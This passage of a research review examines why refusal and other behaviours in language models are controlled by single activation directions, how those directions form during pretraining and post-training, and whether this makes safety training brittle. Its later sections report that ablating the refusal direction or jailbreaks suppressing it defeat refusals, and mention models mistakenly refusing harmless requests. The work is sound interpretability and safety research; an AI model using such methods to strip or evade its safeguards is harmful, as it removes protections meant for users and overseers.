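The odds between two tokens therefore depend only on the difference between their vectors:

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{king} \mid x)}{p(\text{queen} \mid x)} = f(x)^{\mathsf T}\big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big).$$

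Take pairs of words that differ in gender, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Suppose that in each context that leaves gender open, the odds of the masculine word to the feminine word are the same for every pair. Then "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have the same inner product with each of these context vectors. The two differences are equal except in dimensions that the context vectors don't use, so gender has a direction. The odds are the same across pairs if the concepts are statistically independent, but in real text they aren't. For example, rulers and nurses differ in how often they are men.

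Jiang and colleagues' second argument uses contexts that do settle gender, so it doesn't need that condition. After "Her husband was the", the word "queen" is almost impossible, so the inner product above has to become very large. Many token vectors would achieve this, but gradient descent tends towards those whose difference separates masculine contexts from feminine ones by the widest margin. Every pair of words is trained on the same contexts, so all the pairs converge on the same direction. If the context vectors can change too, and start at right angles with equal lengths, the difference between masculine and feminine contexts also turns towards that direction. This is the result that matters for steering, because it means that pushing the context's vector changes which word the model chooses.

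The theorems make strong simplifying assumptions, including that each token reveals the value of every concept and that each context has its own freely adjustable vector instead of one that layers compute. The results on gradient descent also address only one part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the vectors for any one concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. The evidence from LLaMA-2, a real model, is weaker. The average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned more closely with related differences between words than with unrelated ones, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

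Variety matters in this theory too. If training covers too few kinds of context, the direction for one concept can depend on the value of another. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which changing the second concept moves a token's vector one way if the first concept is present and another way if it is absent. Training on more kinds of context separates the two concepts, but these contexts can be mixed together from the start, and the goal never has to change.

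### Which concepts become lines?

The same structure appears in models with no layers. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, studied older models that give each word one vector, based on which other words appear near it. They assume that each attribute of a word multiplies its rate of appearing near another word by some factor. Suppose being masculine multiplies a word's rate of appearing near "throne" by 1.5, and being feminine multiplies it by 0.5. Royalty raises the rate equally for "king" and "queen", so "king" appears near "throne" three times as often as "queen", just as "man" appears there three times as often as "woman". The logarithms of the rates therefore differ by ln 3 in both pairs. The factors vary between neighbouring words but are the same for both pairs, so changing the gender shifts the whole list of logarithms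 by one fixed vector. The pattern persists even if researchers remove pairs such as "king" and "queen" from the text.

Concepts with more than two values can form curves instead. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the time between them. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that word vectors trained on such statistics place the months around a loop, and they find the same shape inside large language models. Historical years form an open curve, although a linear probe can still read the year from it. This explains the loop of weekdays on which straight-line steering failed. It also suggests that refusal should be linear if the model treats it as a yes-or-no attribute, and perhaps not if it comes in degrees or kinds.

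*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that text reveals every concept exactly, and shows that the final activation is then approximately a linear function of the concepts' log probabilities. Under this formula, adding a fixed vector multiplies the odds of a concept by a fixed factor. A vector that multiplies the odds by nine, for example, would raise a 10% probability to 50% and a 50% probability to 90%.

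Word statistics can't be the whole explanation, because a long context almost never occurs twice, which leaves few identical contexts to share a next word. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested what happens without shared next words. They trained small transformers on 800 sequences with eight possible labels, such as "red circle" and "red square". The loss treated these two labels as no more alike than any other pair, but the final activations still grouped by colour and shape early in training. With enough capacity and training time, this grouping largely faded and the labels moved towards equal distances from one another, so the prediction objective doesn't guarantee shared directions.

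Jiang and colleagues' theorems also describe only the last layer of the network. Experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for refusal, truthfulness and four other behaviours worked best at layer 15. *Structure Before Collapse* offers a possible reason, since the geometry of the labels was generally strongest near the output and the shared concepts could remain visible in earlier layers. But Lee and colleagues consider the mismatch an open problem.

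### A truth direction that pays for itself

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), a study of truthfulness, comes closer to explaining a control direction. It starts from the observation that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that recognises one false statement can therefore predict the next one better.

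They trained small transformers on sequences containing two facts, which were either both correct or both random. If a share $\rho$ of the sequences is correct, knowing which kind a sequence is saves

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits when the model predicts the second fact. This is one bit if half the sequences are correct and 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, the model learned a truth direction. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and a linear probe could separate true from false sequences after about 7,500.

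The toy model depended on a normalisation step, which rescales each activation to a standard length. Before this step, the activations for true and false sequences differed in length, but no straight boundary separated them. Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect large models to use exactly this mechanism. But in Llama 3 8B, false statements earlier in the text made the correct answer less likely. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements tended to make it more likely again.

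When every training sequence was correct, the fully trained transformers learned no truth direction. A theory of evolvability would also predict that variety in training matters, so finding that less varied training produces weaker directions would not by itself favour a biological explanation over simpler ones.

Together, these results explain well why some concepts become directions and why a direction can work in many contexts. They explain much less about why removing one direction stops refusals that have many different causes.

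### A stream that every later layer reads

The transformer's design explains how a single vector can affect so much of the network. Elhage and colleagues point out that each layer reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If an early layer writes through $W_O$ and a later one reads through $W_I$, the product $W_I W_O$ acts like a direct connection between them, even with many layers in between. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. In a 32-layer model, a vector added after layer 12 can affect 20 later layers directly.

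*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. Anything an early layer computes about a request must pass through the stream to influence the answer. A researcher can therefore intervene there without finding a separate connection to each later layer.

Layers don't read the stream perfectly linearly, because they normalise it first. If a researcher adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 10, the sum has length 14.1, so normalisation shrinks the original part to 71% of its previous size. Adding a large vector therefore weakens every other signal, which may be one reason why excessive steering makes a model incoherent.

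The shared residual stream cannot explain why some directions matter more than others, because it carries every vector to all the later layers in the same way. Random vectors usually have little effect, so something in training must make those layers respond to particular directions.

The stream's limited space might encourage a network to use few directions for each behaviour. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so many signals must share the space. This fits the finding that larger Qwen models, which have wider streams, have more directions that can control refusal. But limited space doesn't explain why many kinds of refusal would share a dimension when each could instead overlap with something unrelated. Linear structure also doesn't require a stream, since Korchinski and colleagues found it in word vectors,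 which are learned without one.

### Refusal as a shortcut

In shortcut learning, a network fits its training examples with a simpler rule than the one its developers intended. Developers want a model's response to depend on what a request would lead to. But if every dangerous request in the training data is paired with the reply "I cannot help with that", the model can fit the data by detecting a dangerous topic and producing the stock opening. The output then depends on only one bit from the detector, whether the topic is dangerous, and one direction can carry that bit.

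A theoretical result shows how shared wording in replies could merge the activations for different requests. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) found that if a network has enough capacity to fit its training text as well as possible, the activations for contexts followed by the same set of next tokens end up pointing in the same direction within part of the activation space, even if the tokens' frequencies differ. Small transformers trained on simple stories showed this pattern. Requests about malware and harassment have little text in common, but if both lead to "I cannot", the same process could align their activations.

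Applying this to refusal is an inference, since the work doesn't study safety training. Fine-tuning is also much shorter than the theory assumes, and the result concerns the final activations, whereas refusal directions come from earlier layers. Chat models offer some support for the inference, because they mistakenly refuse some harmless requests, as a crude topic detector would.

The shortcut account predicts that varied wording adds dimensions only if the wording depends on the request. If there is one standard refusal and, for simplicity, one standard form of compliance, the final activations need only two positions, which define a line. If the developers instead write eight refusals, each for a different reason, there are nine positions including compliance, and nine equally spaced points need eight dimensions. But if the developers assign the eight wordings at random, every dangerous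 request has the same set of possible openings, so one direction should still be enough.

Even then, one direction might switch refusal off, because a line from compliance to the average refusal would separate compliance from all eight. To test the account, researchers would have to measure the effect of ablation as well as count dimensions.

A shortcut between topic and wording also doesn't explain how models detect harmful requests. A short stage of safety training is unlikely to supply the knowledge needed to recognise that requests for malware and for harassment are both dangerous. The shortcut doesn't explain why models represent harmfulness separately from refusal either.

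### A choice made at one token

Control can also be simple because the model makes a decision in one place. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models that could run code, search the web or ask the user for details. The models had to begin every step with a heading naming what they would do next, such as reasoning or code. For each tool, the researchers computed the difference in means from the tool's heading marker to the reasoning marker, and added it whenever the model was about to choose a heading.

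On mathematics problems, the vector cut Llama 3.1 8B's use of code from 1.93 calls per problem to 0.35, while accuracy fell only from 51% to 48%. Ablating the vector raised the number of calls to 2.25. The vector did more than suppress the word "code", because it still removed 64% of calls when the model had to name its action in a different format. But a vector computed in the new format removed only about 15% of calls in the original one.

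If the vector represented a consistent tendency to avoid tools, activations at tool headings should have pointed away from it. On average they did, but their cosine similarities with the vector varied widely and formed two groups. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activations were nearly at right angles to the vector. This is weaker evidence against a consistent tendency than the wide spread is, because cosine similarity depends on the whole activation. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite signs along the second axis, but their cosine similarities with that axis are only about 0.1 and −0.1.

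The 70-billion-parameter model also showed that a direction can be useful for reading a distinction without controlling the behaviour. A linear probe separated code headings from reasoning headings almost perfectly, but steering along its direction left 1.24 calls per problem, compared with 0.24 when steering with the difference in means.

Chen and colleagues suggest that steering works because the format concentrates the decision into a single token. The equation for "king" and "queen" shows why this could be enough. At the last layer, the odds between two tokens depend on one direction, the difference between their vectors, whatever led the model to prefer one of them. For example, a model might run code because the numbers are large, because the formula is unfamiliar, or because the user asked for it. Each reason could have its own direction, at right angles to the others, without any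 direction representing "a tool is necessary". A push from "code" towards "reasoning" would still prevent all three kinds of call. So a control direction may represent only the outcome of a choice.

Refusal may work like tool use if the first words of an answer determine the rest. A model predicts each token from the earlier ones, so an answer that begins with "I cannot" will usually continue as a refusal. If safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, one choice at the start could explain why a single direction shapes the whole answer.

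This remains a hypothesis even for tool use. The successful interventions were about halfway through the network, where the equation for the last layer doesn't directly apply. It is also unclear why removing the vector increased tool use in the 70-billion-parameter model if the activations at tool headings contained so little of it. A single token is also a poor explanation for directions that control humour or sycophancy, because these can appear anywhere in an answer.

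### Where the predictions differ

Most of the research behind these explanations doesn't discuss refusal, so the predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms.

| Explanation | Do the directions exist in base models? | Do varied training goals matter? | Does varied refusal wording add dimensions? | Are the directions easier to use in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolvability | Yes, because pretraining already makes varied demands | Yes, even if the data contain the same concepts | Perhaps for the wording, but one switch should still control refusal | Yes, if larger models learn to meet more varied demands |
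| Prediction objective | Yes, for concepts that help predict text | No, but the concept itself has to vary in the data | Yes, if the wording reflects a distinction the model has to predict | Perhaps, if a better fit makes directions more consistent |
| Shared stream | No prediction | No | No prediction | Unclear, because more layers read the signal but there is also room for more signals |
| Shortcut | A topic direction may exist, but not its link to refusal | No | Yes, if the wording depends on the request | No, because one bit is enough at any size |
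| Choice at one token | Only if the text calls for the same choice | No | Yes, if the different refusals begin with different words | No, because the format matters more than size |

Finding a direction in a base model would be evidence against a pure shortcut, but it wouldn't distinguish evolvability from the prediction objective. It also matters whether the direction controls behaviour there. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), for example, cites evidence that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early in pretraining. This shows that a probe can detect these concepts, but not that they control what the model does.

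The tool-use experiments give initial but mixed evidence for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that larger models resist steering more. On questions that required current information, the vector removed 33% of searches in the 7-billion-parameter model and 9% in the 70-billion-parameter one. On mathematics there was no steady trend, as the vector removed 86% of code calls in the smallest model, 92% in a 24-billion-parameter model and 77% in the largest.

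The explanations are mostly compatible. The prediction objective could produce directions for harm and other concepts, and the shared stream would make them available to every later layer. Safety training could then connect several of those directions to one stock opening. In that case, control would be linear because of pretraining and low-dimensional because of safety training, and its effects would be broad because the opening determines the rest of the answer. Evolvability could still be part of the explanation if later layers respond to a common signal because of varied demands.

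The simpler explanations and the biological theory disagree most sharply about the effect of varied goals. Comparing a model trained on more varied tasks with one trained on less varied tasks would test this, provided both learned the same facts and concepts. If adding a single vector redirected both models equally well, the simpler explanations would be enough. If it worked much better in the model trained on more varied tasks, the simpler explanations would be missing something that the biological theory predicts.

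## When in training do the directions appear?

To find out when a model's control directions formed, researchers need checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), because the finished model contains no record of it. Few developers publish checkpoints, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo models, and much of the evidence comes from that family.

"Appear" can mean that a concept becomes readable from the activations, that a vector begins to steer the model, or that the vector comes to match the one in the finished assistant. These can happen at very different times.

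### Character traits form early

Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) through 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions such as "be evil", so they described a character called Alex, who either meant harm or didn't, and had the model continue a text about, for example, what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. Another language model graded the continuations. They kept the coherent ones that showed the intended trait, averaged the activations, and took the difference in means.

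They also scale each push to the typical length of the model's activations, which changes a lot during pretraining. A vector of length 5 is a large push if activations have length 10 and a small one if they have length 50.

The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. The evil vector already steered about as well as it ever would, but the humorous vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining. The directions may have formed earlier than 0.22%, but at earlier checkpoints the model couldn't write coherent text about Alex, so there was nothing to average.

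These early vectors also steered the finished assistant, even though a trait's vector at the first usable checkpoint had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with that trait's vector at the end of pretraining. The similarity then rose steadily, and most of the change in direction happened early. Later vectors generally steered the assistant more strongly.

The results were similar in Apertus 8B, which has a different tokenizer and training data. Its vectors worked from the earliest public checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining. The exception was evil, whose vectors hardly affected the chat version when they came from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens.

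### Emotions seem to come much later

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for CrystalCoder, another model with public checkpoints. A vector for anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply, although the model could already write angrily when prompted. Vectors for sadness, surprise and disgust became usable later than those for anger and fear, and gave weaker control.

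The two results may not conflict, because the methods differ considerably. She and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue before testing it, and added every vector at the same fixed strength, without adjusting for the length of the activations. They also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This can miss what the vectors have in common. If four pairs of activations differ by (5, 2), (5, −2), (5, 1) and (5, −1), the average difference is (5, 0), but all the variation is along (0, 1). Running both methods on the same checkpoints would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method rather than from the model or the concepts.

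### Harmfulness is readable before the model learns anything

Maruyama and Pace computed harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the random starting weights to the finished assistant. Their work is an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, and the site's automated filter rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, so it deserves more caution than the papers.

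Researchers compared seven kinds of harmful prompt, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations, with everyday instructions. Even when the weights were close to their starting values, a harmful prompt scored higher along the directions than a harmless one about 90% of the time or more. This doesn't require the network to understand the prompts, because even a random network gives different words different activations, so a direction can pick out words that are common in harmful prompts.

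When a language model reworded the test prompts, the early scores fell to between 60% and 80%. In a stricter test, the harmless prompts had the same structure as the harmful ones and differed only in the harmful content. The starting weights then scored between 50% and 70%, where 50% is chance, and the score mostly rose during training. Readability alone is therefore poor evidence of when a concept forms.

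A harder test was to steer the finished assistant by adding directions taken from six checkpoints. The earliest directions made it incoherent or, after rescaling, had no consistent effect. Directions from about step 100,000 onward, at most a ninth of the way through the first stage of pretraining, changed the refusal rate predictably. With so few checkpoints tested, this effect could have started considerably earlier. Directions taken after post-training had much stronger effects.

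The assistant refused 32% of the test prompts, a mix of harmful and harmless ones. Adding a harmfulness direction could raise the refusal rate to nearly 100%, but subtracting one lowered it only modestly. Harmfulness is apparently one of several contributors to refusal.

The directions changed slowly within each of three periods (early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training) and more between them. One of the sharpest changes came with supervised fine-tuning. But the directions for all seven kinds of harm turned together, and the average activation for harmless prompts shifted at the same checkpoints. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have moved the whole activation space, so the jump is weak evidence of any change specific to harmfulness.

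### Some base models already refuse

Base models refuse many harmful requests, even though they are trained only to continue text. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models.

In two of the base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the chat model's refusal direction made the base model refuse most harmful requests, and ablating it stopped nearly all refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had reinforced an existing mechanism.

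Both models were trained after ChatGPT's release, however, so their pretraining text may have contained its refusals. Commenters on the post added that Qwen 2's pretraining data included instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models, and they suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. A "base model" pretrained on such data may already have had some of the training that usually comes later.

The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half the requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, and ablation didn't stop them. Adding its own refusal direction often made it say that it didn't understand or couldn't help. A commenter on the post reports that Pythia 12B, which was trained on a known public dataset, refused only 13% of the requests. The model refused all of them when a prompt introduced the speaker as a helpful and polite assistant,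 though often by claiming to be incapable. This looks like ordinary text prediction, since a polite assistant in a story would probably refuse too.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched three other base models for the neurons responsible for refusal. The models refused 16% to 48% of a set of harmful requests. With only a selected 1% or less of the candidate neurons switched on, they refused every request, and with only those switched off, they refused none. The search rewarded these two outcomes, so it could have assembled a refusal mechanism from neurons that don't normally work together. Separate searches on the same checkpoint found sets that overlapped by only 26%. But the selected neurons did matter, because switching off the same number of random ones increased harmful answers much less.

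### But the refusal direction is mostly new

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares the refusal direction in the final Olmo 3 7B model with its closest equivalent in the base model. Their cosine similarity is 0.155. Noisy estimates can't explain the low similarity, because correcting for noise raises it only to 0.156. The base model does have a weak precursor of the refusal direction, since 95% of random directions with matching variation had a similarity below 0.070.

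The precursor did not become more similar to the final direction late in pretraining either. Its similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 checkpoints. But all 13 come from the last stage of base training, which trains the model to handle long documents and uses less than 2% of the tokens. The similarity could have changed before then.

During pretraining, a set of directions for moral content reached a similarity of 0.999 to its final pretraining form. SFT then rotated these directions by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.757, and later stages left them there. The 0.155 similarity between the two refusal directions should be compared with 0.757, because 0.999 describes change within pretraining. The refusal directions are 81 degrees apart, so a general rotation of the activation space during SFT would explain only part of the difference.

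*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether directions from a base model still work after post-training. The truthfulness direction from Llama 3.1 8B worked about as well as the post-trained models' own directions at changing their judgements. The base model's refusal direction worked less well. The table shows the share of answers with a refusal phrase when the direction was ablated on harmful requests and when it was added on harmless ones.

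| Model | Source of the direction | Harmful requests, ablated | Harmless requests, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

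The SFT model is another group's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, not an earlier stage of the Instruct model, so the rows don't come from a single training run. In both models, ablating the base model's direction had almost no effect. Adding it worked well in the SFT model but hardly at all in the Instruct model.

Low cosine similarity can explain why adding a direction sometimes works when ablating it doesn't. Suppose an activation consists of an amount $a$ of the refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and an older direction $\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ has a cosine similarity of $c$ with it. Adding $\alpha\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ moves the activation by $\alpha c$ along the refusal direction. Ablating $\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ leaves a component along the refusal direction of

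$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}(a\hat{\mathbf{r}} - ac\,\hat{\mathbf{s}}) = a(1 - c^2).$$

If $c$ is 0.155, adding the older direction has 15.5% of the full effect, and adding a larger multiple of it can make up the difference. Ablating the older direction removes only 2.4% of the refusal signal, with no way to make up the rest.

The same calculation limits what the evidence on traits can show. Adding a vector with a similarity of 0.3 transmits 30% of the push, but ablating it would remove only 9% of the signal. Moskvoretskii and colleagues only added vectors, so their results show that early directions can redirect the assistant, but not that the assistant still depends on them.

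Du and colleagues found that directions transfer poorly from base models to chat models, even in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, where Kissane and colleagues had found good transfer from chat to base. One explanation is that the base model can already turn a certain signal into the words of a refusal, but harmful requests rarely produce that signal. The chat direction would supply the signal, while the base direction would contain little of it and mostly capture how harmful text differs from harmless text. This doesn't easily explain why ablating the chat direction stopped the base models' own refusals. Chatbot text in the pretraining data is a plausible cause of that result.

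### An inherited signal with a new link

If this explanation is right, models should learn to recognise harmful requests in pretraining, and post-training should connect that recognition to refusing. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for the two parts separately in 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

They tested recognition with probes. For refusal, they took the residual stream $\mathbf{h}$ partway through the network and calculated the score $z_k(\mathbf{h})$ that each token $k$ would receive if the model produced its output at that point. They then compared a list $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal words with a list $\mathcal{C}$ of compliance words:

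$$E(\mathbf{h}) = \ln\sum_{k\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_k(\mathbf{h})} - \ln\sum_{k\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_k(\mathbf{h})}$$

A component "writes" refusal if adding its output to the stream raises $E$ more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training didn't systematically improve detection. But refusal writing grew in all 18 pairs. Most of the increase was in the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive writing before post-training and 64% after.

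The chat models received their prompts in a chat format and the base models didn't, which could have exaggerated the increase. But the increase remained in all six pairs that Weng and colleagues tested on identical input. The word lists are a harder limitation to address, because a base model might decline in words that aren't on them.

If recognition and refusal are separate, it should also be possible to weaken one without the other. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found that this happens by accident. They made 138 new versions of eight chat models by fine-tuning them on ordinary data, such as everyday instructions and school mathematics. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

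Harmfulness probes trained on the original chat models were applied unchanged to the new versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as before, even in a version that answered 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. The separation at this token was smaller in versions that answered a larger share of harmful requests.

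Fine-tuning disturbs that last position more generally, since a probe for the length of the request also got worse there, though its decline followed the loss of refusal much less closely. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change at this position causes the weaker refusals. The prompts also came from distinct collections, which makes them easier to separate, and on requests from other collections the separation at the request fell to 84% where refusal had weakened. Still, the model clearly continues to represent requests as harmful after it becomes less likely to refuse them. This is consistent with post-training having added the link between recognizing harm and refusing, although losing a link doesn't prove when it formed.

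### From SFT to reinforcement learning

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tracked refusal through the published stages of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning and the final Instruct model. At each stage, he computed the difference in means at every layer and measured how much ablating it reduced refusals of 60 harmful prompts.

The base model seldom refused, and ablating the refusal direction made almost no difference. Every later version refused nearly all the prompts. Ablation removed some refusals after SFT and substantially more after DPO and later stages. From SFT onward, however, the direction stayed closely aligned with the final one, and its length and the spread of the refusal activations changed little.

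So SFT apparently created the direction, and refusal came to depend on it more heavily later. The two Llama models seem to show a similar pattern, since ablating each model's own direction cut refusals only to 79% in the SFT model but to 1% in the Instruct model. DPO was also the main stage at which Olmo 3 became harder to steer towards evil and sycophancy. SFT had reduced only the effect of the impolite vector, and reinforcement learning added little.

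Comparing released checkpoints can't show that DPO alone caused all this because, as Labunets points out, the stages differ in their data and number of updates as well as their objectives. Earlier training also matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differ in their late pretraining data. They refused at similar rates after SFT but diverged under the same DPO recipe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) finds that three training objectives produce three different directions, all of them different from the base model's.

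### Why the first word matters

Labunets also proposes a reason why SFT produces one dominant direction. Many refusals in the training data begin with the same word, such as "I". Let $\mathbf{w}_k$ be the model's vector for token $k$, $p_k$ the probability it currently gives that token, and $r$ the first token of the refusal it should learn. The loss on that token falls fastest if the final activation moves along

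$$\mathbf{w}_r - \sum_k p_k\mathbf{w}_k,$$

which is towards the refusal's first word and away from the average of what the model currently predicts. If every refusal starts with "I", then $\mathbf{w}_r$ is the same for requests about malware and requests about harassment, and training pushes their activations in much the same way.

Training changes activations only indirectly, through the weights, so the real shift could be different. To measure it, Labunets took one tiny training step on the first word of the response to each prompt and recorded how the activation moved. In a middle layer, where ablation works well, steps towards a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction. Steps towards random English words, or towards the answers the model gave after ablation, moved them the opposite way. The main axis of the shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

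Both the shifts and the refusal activations had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 across 60 prompts, so a few directions accounted for most of the variation. But these training steps started from the finished model, which already had a refusal direction. They show that further refusal training would reinforce that direction, but are only indirect evidence of how it first formed.

The explanation does make a testable prediction, which is that more varied openings should spread refusal over more directions. Labunets proves that the stable rank of the first words themselves is

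$$\frac{N}{\max_k c_k},$$

where $N$ is the number of refusals and $c_k$ is the number that begin with word $k$. If 40 refusals all begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. With eight openings used five times each, it is 8. If 30 begin with "I" and the other ten each begin with a different word, there are 11 openings but the stable rank is only 1.3. A few unusual refusals therefore make little difference while one opening dominates.

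He first tested this without changing the model. He paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from a pool of one to 16 openings and calculated the gradients. Their stable rank rose with the number of openings. It levelled off quickly at the last layer, but was about 2.3 times as high in the middle layer.

Next, he selected sets of 80 prompts that differed in how much the openings of their refusals varied in the training data. In the sets with more varied openings, the model's refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction increased harmful answers less. But the prompts also differed between sets, so something other than the openings could explain these results.

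The third experiment kept the prompts fixed. Labunets fine-tuned the Instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different refusal openings about equally often. To make the comparison fair, he stopped each run at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the refusal activations again had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals.

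This is the most direct evidence that refusal data shapes the refusal direction, but it comes from one small model that could already refuse. Labunets estimated each direction from the same prompts he tested it on, and didn't ablate several directions at once. The runs also took different numbers of steps to reach 60%, and ablation had its largest effect only within a narrow range of steps.

The result is also slightly surprising, because he chose the openings without regard to the question, so one direction should be enough if the shortcut explanation is right. But with only 40 examples, the model could begin to memorise which opening goes with which question, and that would take more than one direction. With thousands of examples, the extra directions might disappear.

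### How the explanations fare

The trait directions fit two of the rival explanations equally well, because text prediction and the varied demands of pretraining should both produce control directions in base models. The order in which the trait directions appear slightly favours text prediction. The evil vector appeared early, and evil characters are common online and simple to imitate, while the humour vector appeared late, and humour is harder to predict. The trait directions are also consistent with the hypothesis that fine-tuning only rescales existing directions.

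Refusal fits that hypothesis badly, at least in Olmo 3, where the final direction shares little with its precursor. It fits the shortcut explanation better. Under that explanation, the base model may already have a direction for harmful topics, but safety training links it to refusal. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 look like counterexamples, unless they learned to refuse from examples in their pretraining text. Pretraining a model with all chatbot text removed could settle this.

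Further evidence supports the idea that refusal is a choice made at one token. When fine-tuning weakens refusal, the change shows up just before the answer starts. In six reasoning models, Weng and colleagues found that harmfulness stayed readable while the model reasoned, but strong refusal writing appeared only when the answer began. Varying only the first words of refusals made ablation less effective.

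That last result fits poorly with the evolvability explanation, which predicts that one switch should still control refusal however the model words it. But ablation only became weaker and didn't fail completely, so the result doesn't refute the explanation. More importantly, none of these studies tested the explanation's most distinctive prediction, which concerns what happens when the goals of training vary and the concepts stay the same. The timing of the directions gives no reason to prefer the evolvability explanation to the simpler ones.

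## Does dependence on one direction make safety training brittle?

Developers can't control everything people do with a model after its release, so its refusals have to be robust. Someone who has the weights can edit them directly. A customer can fine-tune the model on new data, often for an innocent purpose. Any user can send prompts unlike those in the safety training. A company that keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning only has to worry about unusual prompts, but the developer of an open-weight model has to worry about all three.

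Dependence on one direction makes refusal brittle against people who have the model's weights. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, confirmed this in four chat models, where ablating the difference-in-means direction raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%.

A prompt can weaken the activation along a direction, though it can't remove the direction itself. Coalson and Hong found that six different jailbreaks usually did this to the refusal direction, by up to 83%. That might have been a side effect of getting the model to comply, so their follow-up experiment on a version of Gemma 2 9B is more informative. A jailbreak that disguises the wording of a request worked 82% of the time and suppressed 96% of the activation along the refusal direction. When they restored the missing activation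 while the model answered, the success rate fell to zero. Adding a random vector of the same length instead left it at 80%, so in this model the jailbreak works by suppressing activation along the refusal direction.

It is less clear whether dependence on one direction makes safety training vulnerable to later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusal while the model still represents requests as harmful, but the link between that representation and refusal could break whether it had one dimension or many. An older explanation, that safety training changes too little of the answer, doesn't involve directions.

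### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave several models 330 harmful instructions. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The base version gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions, but this fell to 2% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". In the base version of Gemma 7B, the same opening cut harmful answers from 85% to 1%. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful answers by changing only the first few words of a model's response.

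To find out whether chat models had learned this shortcut, Qi and colleagues ran each chat model and its base model on the same harmful answers. They compared the two models' predictions at each token $k$ using the KL divergence,

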